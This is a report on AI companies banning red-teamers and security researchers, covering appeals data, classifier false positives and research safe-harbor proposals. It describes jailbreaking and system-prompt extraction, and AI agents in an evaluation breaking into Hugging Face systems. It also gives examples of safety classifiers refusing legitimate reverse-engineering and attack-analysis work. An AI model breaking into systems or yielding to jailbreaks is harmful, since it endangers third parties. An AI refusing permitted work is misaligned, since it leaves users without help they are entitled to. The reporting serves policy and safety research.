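That doesn't quite match the complaints, since users described refusals, not a switch to another model. Both could be accurate, because the older model may also refuse. Cornelißen says Opus 4.8 still does the work. The false alarms on Claude Code's bug tracker include one for a user examining a network driver for their own 3D printer and another for a user taking apart an old video game.

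A researcher who gets a refusal keeps their account and its credit, but log4j lost both for 11 days. On the evidence from that autumn, OpenAI punished more severely than Anthropic, which blocked more openly. 凤凰网 nevertheless presents OpenAI as opening up and Anthropic as clamping down.

### Why the classifier cannot tell

A security researcher looking for flaws in a home router takes the same steps as an attacker. Both extract the router's software, decompile it, look for places where it fails to check the data it receives, and send it a malformed message to see if it crashes. They differ only at the end, when the researcher reports the flaw to the manufacturer and the attacker uses it to break into people's home networks. Even writing a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get in, doesn't show that someone is an attacker, because researchers often need one to convince the manufacturer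 that the flaw is real.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) concedes the point with a shorter example, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code." It could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from a thief who has copied someone else's code, because the only sign of ownership is the word "my," which anyone can type.

log4j says he stopped well before that stage, since he wanted to know what his television was collecting and had no need of a way into it. But his first steps were the same. If a classifier waits until someone asks for an exploit, an attacker will already have done the groundwork. If it reacts to decompiling, it catches people who are curious about their own gadgets. This is presumably what Gogineni meant by difficult decision boundaries.

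Ownership causes a similar problem. Anthropic's usage policy forbids looking for flaws in other people's systems without permission, but Cornelißen points out that it doesn't rule out research on systems the user owns. The classifier's only input is the task, and a Samsung television's software is the same whether or not the user owns the television.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's safeguards are now better at connecting separate conversations. The company also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors them more widely. These changes should catch an attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking pieces, but a security researcher who spends a month taking a television apart could look just as suspicious.

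### Why the rules became stricter in 2026

OpenAI's stated reason is that its models became much better at hacking. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most capable model for cybersecurity so far, and started vetting people who wanted fuller access. In September it announced that its next model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, it found a way to take over a computer when its browser opened a web page.

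OpenAI had also just had an accident during a hacking evaluation, when AI agents it was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI says that Astra wasn't involved and that the company's usual safeguards, which it had turned off for the test, would probably have stopped the attack. It paused some training for two weeks and added stronger protections before releasing Astra.

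OpenAI said it expected these protections to affect innocent users, with "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and that even work with no apparent connection to security might stop partway. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that, without safeguards, the same abilities that help defenders could "make attackers more effective".

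Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to jailbreak it for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gives no figure for how often Astra refuses legitimate work, which would be more relevant to log4j's case. It is also unclear whether log4j was using Astra, so his ban may have come from older safeguards.

These are strong reasons to withhold some answers but weaker reasons to close an account, because a ban adds protection mainly against people who would keep trying until a prompt worked. Nothing in log4j's description of his work suggests that he was one of them, though OpenAI could see his prompts, which aren't public.

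### The move to local models

Koebler's less flattering explanation is that big AI companies are protecting other big companies from customers who want control of the devices they own. He contrasts this with the industry's readiness to copy the internet for training. Some of his evidence is weak. He mentions that Decomp.wtf, a tool for decompiling games, had shut down, but its author told users it closed because other people who decompile games had objected.

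Matt Brown, a security researcher who analyzes devices, thinks the companies are under pressure not to help criminals and set their filters too strictly. VPNLab reports that every block Brown has seen on reverse engineering fell under the "cyber" category. OpenAI's decision to restore log4j's account fits Brown's explanation better than Koebler's. Copyright may still play a part at Anthropic, which has separately confirmed that it doesn't allow Claude Code to clone games.

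Koebler and Brown agree that researchers will move to open-weight models on their own machines as a result. Brown is buying the hardware to do it, because the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He recently used one such model, GLM 5.3, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

Hugging Face had the same experience while investigating OpenAI's break-in. 凤凰网 reports that it first tried Claude, which kept refusing because its safeguards misclassified the analysis of an attack as an attack. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to decode the attackers' data and reconstruct about 17,000 actions. Working locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive material on its systems, which was a good reason to do so regardless of the refusals.

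The critics are right that a ban does little to prevent work that a downloadable model can already do, and reading a television's software seems to be such work. Once a researcher switches to a downloadable model, the AI company can no longer see what they are doing, and it would also miss a real criminal who switched. But OpenAI's greatest worry is a model that can break into hardened systems unaided. If downloadable models can't yet do that, restricting access to one that can still gives defenders some time.

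Ordinary owners probably lose the most. Brown has the skill and money to run his own model, whereas someone who only wants to know what their television sends to Samsung may have neither.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI published the current version of its *Usage policies* (2026) on October 21, two days before log4j reported his ban, so it was not a response to the dispute. It took effect on November 20. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) describes the change as a rule for intermediaries, which now need OpenAI's approval to give their own users direct access to its models. This could make it harder for a banned researcher to buy access through a reseller, which chasepd could do with Claude.

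Gogineni promised a fix, but OpenAI has not announced what it changed in its classifiers. For now, the company formally directs people who do this work to apply for Daybreak Blue. It doesn't guarantee approval, and for programmers the approval covers only a named person or service, project, model and product. A researcher with permission to use one OpenAI product for security work can therefore still run into the ordinary safeguards in another.

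## Appeals and reinstatement

A banned tester who doesn't know anyone at the company has to rely on its official appeals process. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one, and Anthropic publishes how many appeals it receives and how many succeed. Midjourney's terms don't mention one.

### OpenAI's appeal

OpenAI's ban email includes a link to appeal. A user who can't open the email can fill in a separate form, and one who never received an email has to contact support. OpenAI asks for the user's account details and an explanation of why the ban was a mistake. A tester can describe the research in the explanation, but OpenAI doesn't say that research is grounds for reversing a ban. The explanation is hard to write if the notice gave only a category, as log4j's did.

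In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI said that a human agent reviewed appeals against account terminations, and that people had typically also reviewed the violations that led to the terminations. The company's current help page doesn't say who reviews appeals. *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), the moderation page on OpenAI's Italian site, says only that the company "may reassess" a decision, but commits it to reversing a ban if the appeal succeeds. It also warns that misuse of the complaints process may lead to further action, but doesn't define misuse.

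Some customers doubt that a person reads their appeals. In the forum post *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a subscriber who lost an account on June 25, 2026 wrote that every appeal brought an automated reply upholding the decision. A person may have reviewed the appeals before OpenAI sent standard replies, but the subscriber had no way to tell. In the thread *Account Deactivated*, someone looked up a rejected user's support case and recommended a second appeal, but the user replied that the system wouldn't accept one.

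An account may stay closed even after the company admits an error. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that a fault had closed some accounts by mistake. According to IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), the company reported a full recovery in under three hours, but five hours later it was still finding more affected users. In another thread whose title also begins *Account Deactivated*, a user reported winning an appeal but never regaining access. *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error* describes the same problem, along with the loss of more than two years of conversations and prepaid API credit. None of these users describes testing a model, but a tester would go through the same system.

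OpenAI doesn't refund payments unless the law requires it, and it has separate terms for prepaid credit. It promises to refund unused services if it discontinues them, but this doesn't help banned users. In *My account has been deactivated*, one customer reported losing access to a balance of about $400. OpenAI's help page on closures doesn't describe any way for a banned user to export conversations.

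If the appeal fails, an individual user can take OpenAI to arbitration after trying for 60 days to settle the dispute informally. Users can also go to small claims court, where log4j might recover the $500 but a researcher probably couldn't get an account back. People in the European Union have further rights under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions an internal complaints system for certain moderation decisions and out-of-court dispute settlement.

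### Anthropic's appeal

Users banned by Anthropic appeal from inside the banned account, and Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews the appeal. The appeal screen also lets them export their data or delete the account, so they can recover their conversations without winning the appeal. However, Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. A red-teamer's evidence of a flaw is usually the conversations that broke the rules, so Anthropic may withhold them. Anthropic describes the export only for its free and paid Claude subscriptions, not for API accounts.

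A user who wants to contest a warning has to email the company. If Anthropic has put a whole organization on hold, a member in good standing can click a button to request a review.

Anthropic doesn't promise to tell a banned user which rule or conversation led to the ban. Its earlier appeal form, *Account Ban Appeal*, required a name and email addresses but made the message to the company optional, and users had to decide for themselves what to address in it.

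Anthropic's support page on appeals doesn't mention refunds. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination*, a third-party summary of the terms, says that users get no refund of prepaid subscription fees if Anthropic closes their account for breaking the terms. But Anthropic refunded chasepd's subscription, though it kept the API balance, so it may be more generous in practice than its terms require.

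Since July 2026, some users have also been able to appeal by proving their identity with a government document, and they may have to take a selfie as well. An Anthropic spokesperson said this route is for a "small subset of users" whom the company has flagged but not banned, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. An outside firm, Persona, keeps the images, and Anthropic can consult them when reviewing an appeal, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

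An identity check can help someone whom Anthropic suspects of using a fake account. It is less useful to a red-teamer because it doesn't show why they asked for bomb-making instructions. Pliny, who uses a pseudonym, would also have to reveal his real name, and an undercover investigator would have to end the test.

### Midjourney's terms

Midjourney's terms don't say where a banned user should send an appeal, who would review the ban or whether the user will learn the reason for it. Longpre and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that the company had an appeals process, so one may exist outside the terms.

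A banned user could try the procedure for legal disputes in the terms. If the two sides don't settle within 30 days, the case goes to arbitration in Santa Clara County, California. Each side pays for its own lawyers and experts, whatever the result, so a user would probably spend far more than the subscription was worth.

Users still own their images after they cancel a subscription, but Midjourney doesn't promise that a banned user can download them. The company's license to use the images continues after the agreement ends, so it could keep using images that the banned user can no longer open.

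### What Anthropic's totals show

Anthropic (2026) confirms the totals for the second half of 2025: 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Appeals equaled 3.6% of bans. Reversals equaled 3.3% of appeals and 0.12% of bans, or about one ban in 850. The totals Anthropic (2026) published in July 2026 are much higher.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as share of bans | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
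|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while reversals rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become better at recognizing them, or become more willing to let people back, but the totals can't separate these explanations. The wave of wrongful automatic bans in January 2026 fits the first.

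The periods may not be fully comparable either. For late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), Anthropic described enforcement against violations of its usage policy. Its 2026 updates also mention its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. If the earlier counts left out bans under those rules, part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of ban. Some appeals in each period must also concern bans from the period before.

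None of these percentages is the false-positive rate, which strictly means the share of legitimate users whom Anthropic wrongly bans. Calculating that rate would require the number of legitimate users, which Anthropic doesn't publish with these totals. The totals also don't show what share of bans are wrong.

The published totals for the first half of 2026 do not establish how many bans were mistakes. If each reversal corrected a separate mistake, at least 0.37% of the bans were wrong, but the true rate could be much higher. If it were 5%, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 570,000 accounts, and only about 7% of those users would have regained access, even if it had decided every appeal correctly.

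Many wrongly banned people probably never appeal, because they don't know how, used Claude only occasionally or find it easier to switch to a competitor. Many banned accounts are also probably spam or duplicates whose owners don't bother to appeal. These accounts lower the share of bans reversed without reflecting how Anthropic treats real people. The 10.6% success rate for appeals has a different bias, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than guilty ones. Mistakes are therefore probably more common among appealed bans than among all bans, though reviewers may also wrongly reject some valid appeals.

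Anthropic doesn't publish separate appeal figures for researchers, and their success rate could be well above or below the average. A red-teamer may be easy to recognize as harmless, especially with a published paper or a university address. But one who jailbroke Claude without permission did break the usage policy, so a reviewer could reject the appeal without getting the facts wrong. Unlike a wrongly flagged recruiter, who can deny any violation, this red-teamer has to ask for an exception.

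Social media platforms reverse a much larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users challenged through the platforms' internal systems under the DSA. That total includes deleted or hidden posts, which a reviewer can often judge by reading a single item, whereas a Claude account may contain months of conversations. The gap is a reason to ask Anthropic how it reviews appeals, but it isn't good evidence that Anthropic rejects too many.

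### OpenAI's missing totals

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. It does give figures for other matters in the first half of 2026, including 620 government requests for user data other than the content of conversations and 126,597 reports about child safety.

OpenAI's EU reporting includes data on complaints in separate spreadsheets, but even complete figures would be hard to compare with Anthropic's because they cover only users in the EU and OpenAI classifies warnings as suspensions of service. A total of the suspensions would therefore include people who never lost access.

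### The documented cases compared

Most of the testers' cases involve OpenAI or Midjourney. Steinberger and Getman were developers, not testers, but their bans show how Anthropic handled complaints that attracted attention. Nearly all the entries rely on the banned person's description of events. A "yes" under "admitted error" means the person posted an email in which the company admitted the error.

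| Case | Provider | Apparent trigger | Stated reason | Route of appeal | Time to reinstatement | Error admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justin T. Brown, by June 2023 | Midjourney | Fake photos of politicians | None given directly, he says | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reid Southen, from December 2023 | Midjourney | Posting near-copies of film frames | None, he says | Unknown | None reported | None known |
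| Tim Boucher, February 2024 | Midjourney | Publishing nudes, then press coverage | Link to general guidelines | Email to billing address | None reported | None known |
| o1 users, September 2024 | OpenAI | Jailbreaks or mentions of reasoning | "Attempting to circumvent safeguards" | None reported | Not applicable (warnings) | None known |
| Pliny, April 2025 | OpenAI | Unknown, probably his prompts | "Violent activity" and "weapons creation" | Contact at the company | About a day | Yes |
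| chasepd, by January 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown, suspects security work | Violations of terms of service | Official appeal | None after almost two months | None known |
| GAO's covert account, 2026 | One of four, unnamed | Prompts about planning an attack | Unknown | None known | None known | Unknown |
| log4j, October 2026 | OpenAI | Reverse engineering a television, he says | "Cyber Abuse" | Unknown, also posted on X | 11 days | Yes |
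| Peter Steinberger, April 2026 (developer) | Anthropic | Unknown | Suspicious activity | Post on X | Same morning | Unknown |
| Alex Getman, August 2026 (developer) | Anthropic | Unknown, suspects GPT-5.6 setup | Suspicious signals | Official appeal and post on X | A few hours | Reported, but disputed |

Xfire did report that Midjourney banned Southen for allegedly violating its terms, but the article doesn't name a rule.

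Of the seven banned testers, only Pliny and log4j are known to have been reinstated, both by OpenAI. Only chasepd is known to have filed an official appeal, so these cases provide almost no evidence about how well the appeal forms work.

### Whether publicity works better than the form

The campaign site No AI Lockout claims that a public post "can sometimes force a platform to look again". Steinberger's case supports this, since an Anthropic engineer publicly offered help after seeing his post. Showing that publicity works better than the official form would require a comparison with people who used only the form.

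Publicity alone isn't enough to get an account back. Southen and Boucher attracted more press coverage than most of the others, and neither has reported being reinstated. The company may matter more than the amount of attention, because all four known reinstatements came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The subject of the publicity may matter too. Southen and Boucher had embarrassed Midjourney before it banned them, whereas Steinberger and Getman complained about a ban that Anthropic could easily undo.

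log4j's reinstatement is also weak evidence for publicity. He waited much longer than Pliny, who had contacted someone at OpenAI. The company may have restored log4j because of the attention, or because an ordinary review reached his account. On June 5, OpenAI returned many accounts within hours after finding a fault, and their owners didn't all need to be well known.

A larger collection of public cases would still leave out most appeals that succeeded without publicity. For example, 100 unknown testers might use the form and 30 might get their accounts back. If one in ten of the 70 unsuccessful testers complains publicly, but only one in a hundred of the successful ones mentions it, outsiders will see about seven failures and probably no successes.

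Suppose ten famous testers have the same 30% chance of reinstatement as unknown testers, but the press covers only the famous ones. Outsiders will see three successes among the famous and none among the unknown, and will conclude that fame helps, even though it makes no difference in this example. The numbers are invented, but the bias is probably real. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, and very few of those people appear in any public account.

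The companies could answer the question from their records. They would need the date and reason for each ban, the dates of the appeal and the decision, the outcome, and whether the user had posted publicly or contacted an employee before the decision. An analyst could then compare users banned from the same product for the same reason, with and without publicity. The analyst would need to measure speed separately from success, since attention might speed up a decision without changing it.

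Even that comparison could mislead if people with stronger cases are more willing to go public. To check, a company could give a random sample of decided appeals to new reviewers who don't know which ones attracted attention. If publicity had changed the outcomes, the original reviewers would have reversed more of the publicized bans than the new reviewers did, but about the same number of the others. The same method could estimate how many bans are wrong if the sample also included bans that were never appealed. To calculate a rate for researchers, the company would also have to record which of the sampled users were doing research.

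Outsiders could collect weaker evidence by recording testers' bans on the day they happen, before anyone knows how the appeals will end. They would then see the successful appeals that get no publicity as well as the failed ones, at least among testers who agreed to take part.

Some official data may become available in Europe. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, which puts it under the DSA's strictest rules. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these rules start to apply in January 2027 and will require independent audits and let vetted researchers request data from OpenAI. But researchers can request data only to study systemic risks and what OpenAI does to reduce them, so they would have to show that appeals are relevant to such a risk. The designation is also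 based on ChatGPT's search function, and it isn't settled how much of the rest of the chatbot it covers, which is where most jailbreaking happens.

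## Unreported cases and the proposed protection for researchers

The cases above are only those made public. The main evidence that there are others is a March 2024 statement by Longpre and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each banned accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The 23 authors kept most of the researchers anonymous.

The documented cases from before March 2024, those of Brown, Southen and Boucher, all involve Midjourney. If the paper's account is correct, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had each banned at least one researcher by then too. Inflection doesn't appear in any of the public cases.

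### How the authors knew

The authors relied on their own experience and on informal discussions with colleagues who also test AI systems, rather than on a survey. They call this an imperfect sample because everyone in it had chosen to do safety research. It leaves out people who decided against such work, had no access to the models, or gave up because they feared legal trouble.

The sample therefore can't be used to estimate what share of testers get banned, but it is enough to establish that some bans happened, provided the authors reported them accurately. They had an interest in making the problem look serious, since they were arguing for protection. But they also wrote that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, which weakens their case and makes the rest of their account more believable.

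Their colleagues also said that many researchers waited to see what happened to the first people who tried a kind of test, then copied whatever had seemed safe. Some had reason to choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or to share findings only with close contacts. The colleagues also described a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped researchers get into the company's access programs. Researchers who need a company's goodwill have a reason to keep quiet about a ban.

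Others avoid the risk by attacking models that nobody can lock them out of. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the 22,500 attacks of their main experiment on five open-weight models. Open-weight models also make experiments easier to repeat, so the choice doesn't show that they feared a ban. But if fear does push researchers toward these models, a list of bans won't include those cases.

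Some bans are public but easy to miss. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) discusses *MasterKey*, a study in which Gelei Deng and colleagues tested ways to jailbreak chatbots. They left Ernie, made by the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiments, partly because it worked best in Chinese and partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspension. They later tested Ernie, but said the risk of suspension kept the test small. They reported no such trouble with OpenAI's, Microsoft's or Google's chatbots.

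Reports that leave out names can also make one case look like two. In 2024, a group of academics that included Longpre told the Copyright Office about a company that had banned an unnamed researcher for showing that its model readily made copyrighted images. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) reproduces their description of the case. The researcher is almost certainly Southen, since the company also banned his later accounts and changed its terms. The description wrongly presents Midjourney's threat to "come find You" as new, when that clause was already in the terms.

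Nobody can calculate the total number of cases from this evidence. Anthropic does not say how many of the 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first half of 2026 belonged to researchers. A hypothetical share of one in 100,000 would be 114 accounts in six months, far more than the number of public cases from all companies since 2023, so a company's totals could easily hide such cases.

### What the companies disclosed in 2024

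The authors also compared the published policies of seven AI companies. The table gives their main findings on enforcement and on legal safe harbors, which are promises not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. A "no" means they found no evidence, so a company may have had an unpublished procedure.

| Company | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons for enforcement | Had an appeals process | Legal safe harbor |
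|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Security and some model-safety research |
| Google | No | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Security research only |
| Inflection | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No | Security research only |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No, but it allowed adversarial testing |

None of the seven companies gave users a specific reason when it blocked a prompt or acted against an account. Google and Inflection came closest, giving fairly detailed explanations that were not specific to the prompt. The paper found no evidence showing whether any company restored researchers' accounts once it understood what they had been doing.

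The existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as those that gave access to other people's accounts, and usually did not cover jailbreaks. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow the rules and still lose the protection.

Parts of the table are out of date, since Anthropic now has an appeals process.

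### The two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. One, a legal safe harbor, would commit a company not to sue anyone whose good-faith research followed its rules for reporting flaws. The company would waive the terms of service that forbid such testing and treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. If somebody else sued, the company would say publicly that the research was done in good faith. The promise would not protect researchers from criminal charges, which a company has no power to rule out.

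In return, researchers would have to stay within the systems open to testing, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would usually have to keep the details confidential for 90 days after reporting a flaw.

A company could keep that promise and still close the researcher's account. The technical safe harbor therefore covers bans. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it penalized by mistake. It also could not restrict research merely because the findings might hurt its interests.

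The paper describes two ways to do this. In the first, trusted outside bodies such as universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each body gets its own API keys, which let the company trace requests back to it, and is responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's data on social media users. The paper suggests that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing resources with researchers, help choose the bodies, because a company choosing alone might pick only a few friendly ones.

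The second is a review after the ban, with published criteria and ideally an independent reviewer. An appendix combines the two. Researchers register their names, API keys, institutions, timelines and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When software flags an account, the company looks for a registration. If there isn't one, it may ban the account. If there is, it checks three things:

- whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution
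- whether the violations match the registered plan
- whether the researcher has broken the rules on disclosure, for example by publishing a flaw without notice

The company could still ban a registered researcher if it had concerns, but it would then have to give the reasons to the institution or the project's supervisor. An appeal would have a fair deadline, such as 30 days.

### Could an attacker pose as a researcher?

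One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, not on what they call themselves. It would not cover someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud or who ignored the disclosure rules. The argument comes from an earlier proposal to protect people who study social media.

The reply works well for lawsuits, because a company decides whether to sue after the event, when it can look at what the person did with the results. A court can then check the company's judgment, so a fraudster gains nothing by having claimed to be a researcher.

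Judging good faith after the fact works less well for bans, which are partly meant to stop harm before it happens. GAO's investigators got what they wanted from all four chatbots in under 12 hours, so a finding weeks later that a user had acted in bad faith could come too late. The proposal would therefore have someone check researchers in advance, or at least when a ban occurs. But this leaves universities to judge who is acting in good faith. A university that must answer for misuse will be careful about whom it approves, and will probably be most careful with strangers.

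At an April 2024 hearing, Morgan Reed, president of the trade group ACT | The App Association, argued on the companies' side that a red-teamer who doesn't contact the company first is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker" (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing* transcript, 2024). He thought it good practice to block such a person's email address and credit card. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, who was arguing for the researchers, did not dispute the company's right to do so and said he wanted protection from liability under copyright law, not from bans.

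Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs more engagement with counterarguments and more evidence about its effects.

### Would it have helped the known testers?

Southen is the paper's main example, but the version of the protection in its appendix would not have prevented his first ban. He had not registered his research, did not belong to a research institution, and posted his findings immediately instead of giving Midjourney 90 days. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus, might have been able to register the work he and Southen later did together. The broader promise of a transparent appeal would have helped Southen more, because Midjourney would have had to give a reason for the ban. Even so, a 30-day review starting at the first ban would have ended about two weeks after he and Marcus published their article.

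Marco Figueroa, whom OpenAI warned for jailbreaking o1, had a better chance of protection because he worked for Mozilla, which might have qualified as a trusted organization. But o1 had only just come out, so he would have needed a standing registration that covered new models, and OpenAI would have had to check it before sending its automatic email. The appendix also deals with bans, not warnings. The protection would probably have excluded any attempt to extract the hidden reasoning, since the authors expect companies to insist on protecting their intellectual property.

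The proposal would have offered Pliny little. He would have failed the form's first question, which asks for a name, and he has no known institution and is famous for publishing jailbreaks. OpenAI also restored his account in about a day, well within the 30 days proposed for an appeal.

GAO could easily have proved its identity, but registering with the companies would have spoiled its covert test. An outside body could avoid this problem by keeping the registration secret and confirming it only after a ban, so that registering would not prevent the ban. A special API key would not have worked either, because the investigators needed ordinary accounts.

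The proposal suits testers such as a university lab that plans its experiments months ahead and runs them through an API. Most of the authors work at universities, so the anonymous researchers they had in mind may well work this way too. The proposal would do much less for artists, hobbyists and independent security researchers, who account for most of the public cases.

### The open letter and OpenAI's change

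In late January 2024, before the paper came out, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The paper described this as the closest any company had come to its proposal, but called the scope unclear. The safe harbor was a legal promise, and it didn't stop OpenAI from warning Figueroa that September. He may not have qualified anyway, since he wasn't working as an academic.

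The authors released an open letter with the paper. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes its two requests, a legal safe harbor and independent reviewers to decide on researchers' applications for access. More than 350 researchers and other professionals signed it. The signatures are good evidence that the worry was widespread, but they are not good evidence of how often companies banned anyone.

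In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre accused AI companies of "implicitly threatening to ban" people who expose safety flaws. In 2025, many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, company programs to receive them, and a way to pass each report to other developers whose models might share the flaw.

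### The Copyright Office's refusal

The researchers also sought protection from the US government. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers already had one. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council and the academics wanted it to cover other harmful outputs as well.

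The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in favor of protecting such research. Opponents included groups representing film studios, record companies and game publishers, which feared that an exemption for anything containing AI could cover DVD players and streaming services.

In October 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, for two main reasons. The first was that the companies' control of their own platforms was blocking the research and would continue to do so regardless of copyright law. The office cited a statement in Longpre and colleagues' own paper that legal safe harbors don't prevent account suspensions.

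The second was that the researchers probably weren't breaking Section 1201. A banned tester who opens a new account with a valid login has not bypassed an access control. Neither has someone who writes a clever prompt, because the model processes it like any other. An exemption might do harm by implying that people it didn't cover were breaking the law.

The office found the evidence of harm unpersuasive. It accepted that Southen's bans showed some effect on research, but noted that he had opened more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney had not threatened him under Section 1201, and the paper gave no support for its claim that the bans had cost hundreds of dollars. The office also pointed to several studies of closed models by researchers who had reported no trouble.

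This was a sensible reading of the law, but it does not help a banned tester. Southen finished because he could keep paying for new accounts and Midjourney kept failing to stop him from opening them, whereas a researcher who obeyed the ban would have had to stop.

Although the office refused the exemption, it largely gave the researchers the clarification they had asked for, that jailbreaking and opening new accounts fall outside Section 1201. It added that this was "not an approval of this conduct". A company can still treat a new account as a breach of contract, and other laws may apply. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt would break Section 1201, which could matter to Pliny, who publishes what he says are system prompts.

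An official told IPWatchdog that refusing the exemption was not a judgment on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The office had called the research valuable and likely noninfringing. The next regular rulemaking is due in 2027.

### What companies promise in 2026

As of December 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Midjourney is known to have publicly promised not to ban good-faith testers. The clearest wording from any developer may still be Cohere's from 2024, which Longpre and colleagues quote. Cohere said that "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks are allowable" if testers immediately reported any forbidden output and used it only to document the attack. This removes the usual reason for a ban, though it doesn't promise that testers won't be banned.

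The main new protection on offer is a standard safe harbor for AI research, which HackerOne launched in January 2026 and other companies can adopt. HackerOne runs programs that pay people for finding flaws. Its *Safe Harbor* says it covers tests of unintended outputs and "safety bypasses", which would include many jailbreaks. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorized. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* lists a commitment not to take legal action, and CyberScoop adds that companies will support researchers if third parties pursue them over authorized work.

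Those commitments are close to the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but they don't expressly rule out a ban. A company that closed a tester's account but didn't sue could argue that it had kept its word. The tester could reasonably reply that it makes little sense to ban someone for authorized work. Each company decides whether to adopt the safe harbor and can authorize tests only of its own systems. Companies that have adopted it can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, which testers can check for before they start.

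Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says the company runs bounty programs through HackerOne, including for flaws in its classifiers, and gives users an email address for reporting jailbreaks. Using HackerOne doesn't by itself mean that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) also widened the range of reports it accepts by announcing a Safety Bug Bounty for serious risks that don't count as security flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these include hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent and agents that leak data. In a separate policy on security flaws, OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and tells people to report them through other channels.

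Both companies invite people to report jailbreaks, but neither invitation clearly exempts them from the company's rule against jailbreaking. A tester who reports a jailbreak found outside an approved program may therefore be giving the company evidence of a violation and identifying the account responsible, which the company could then ban.
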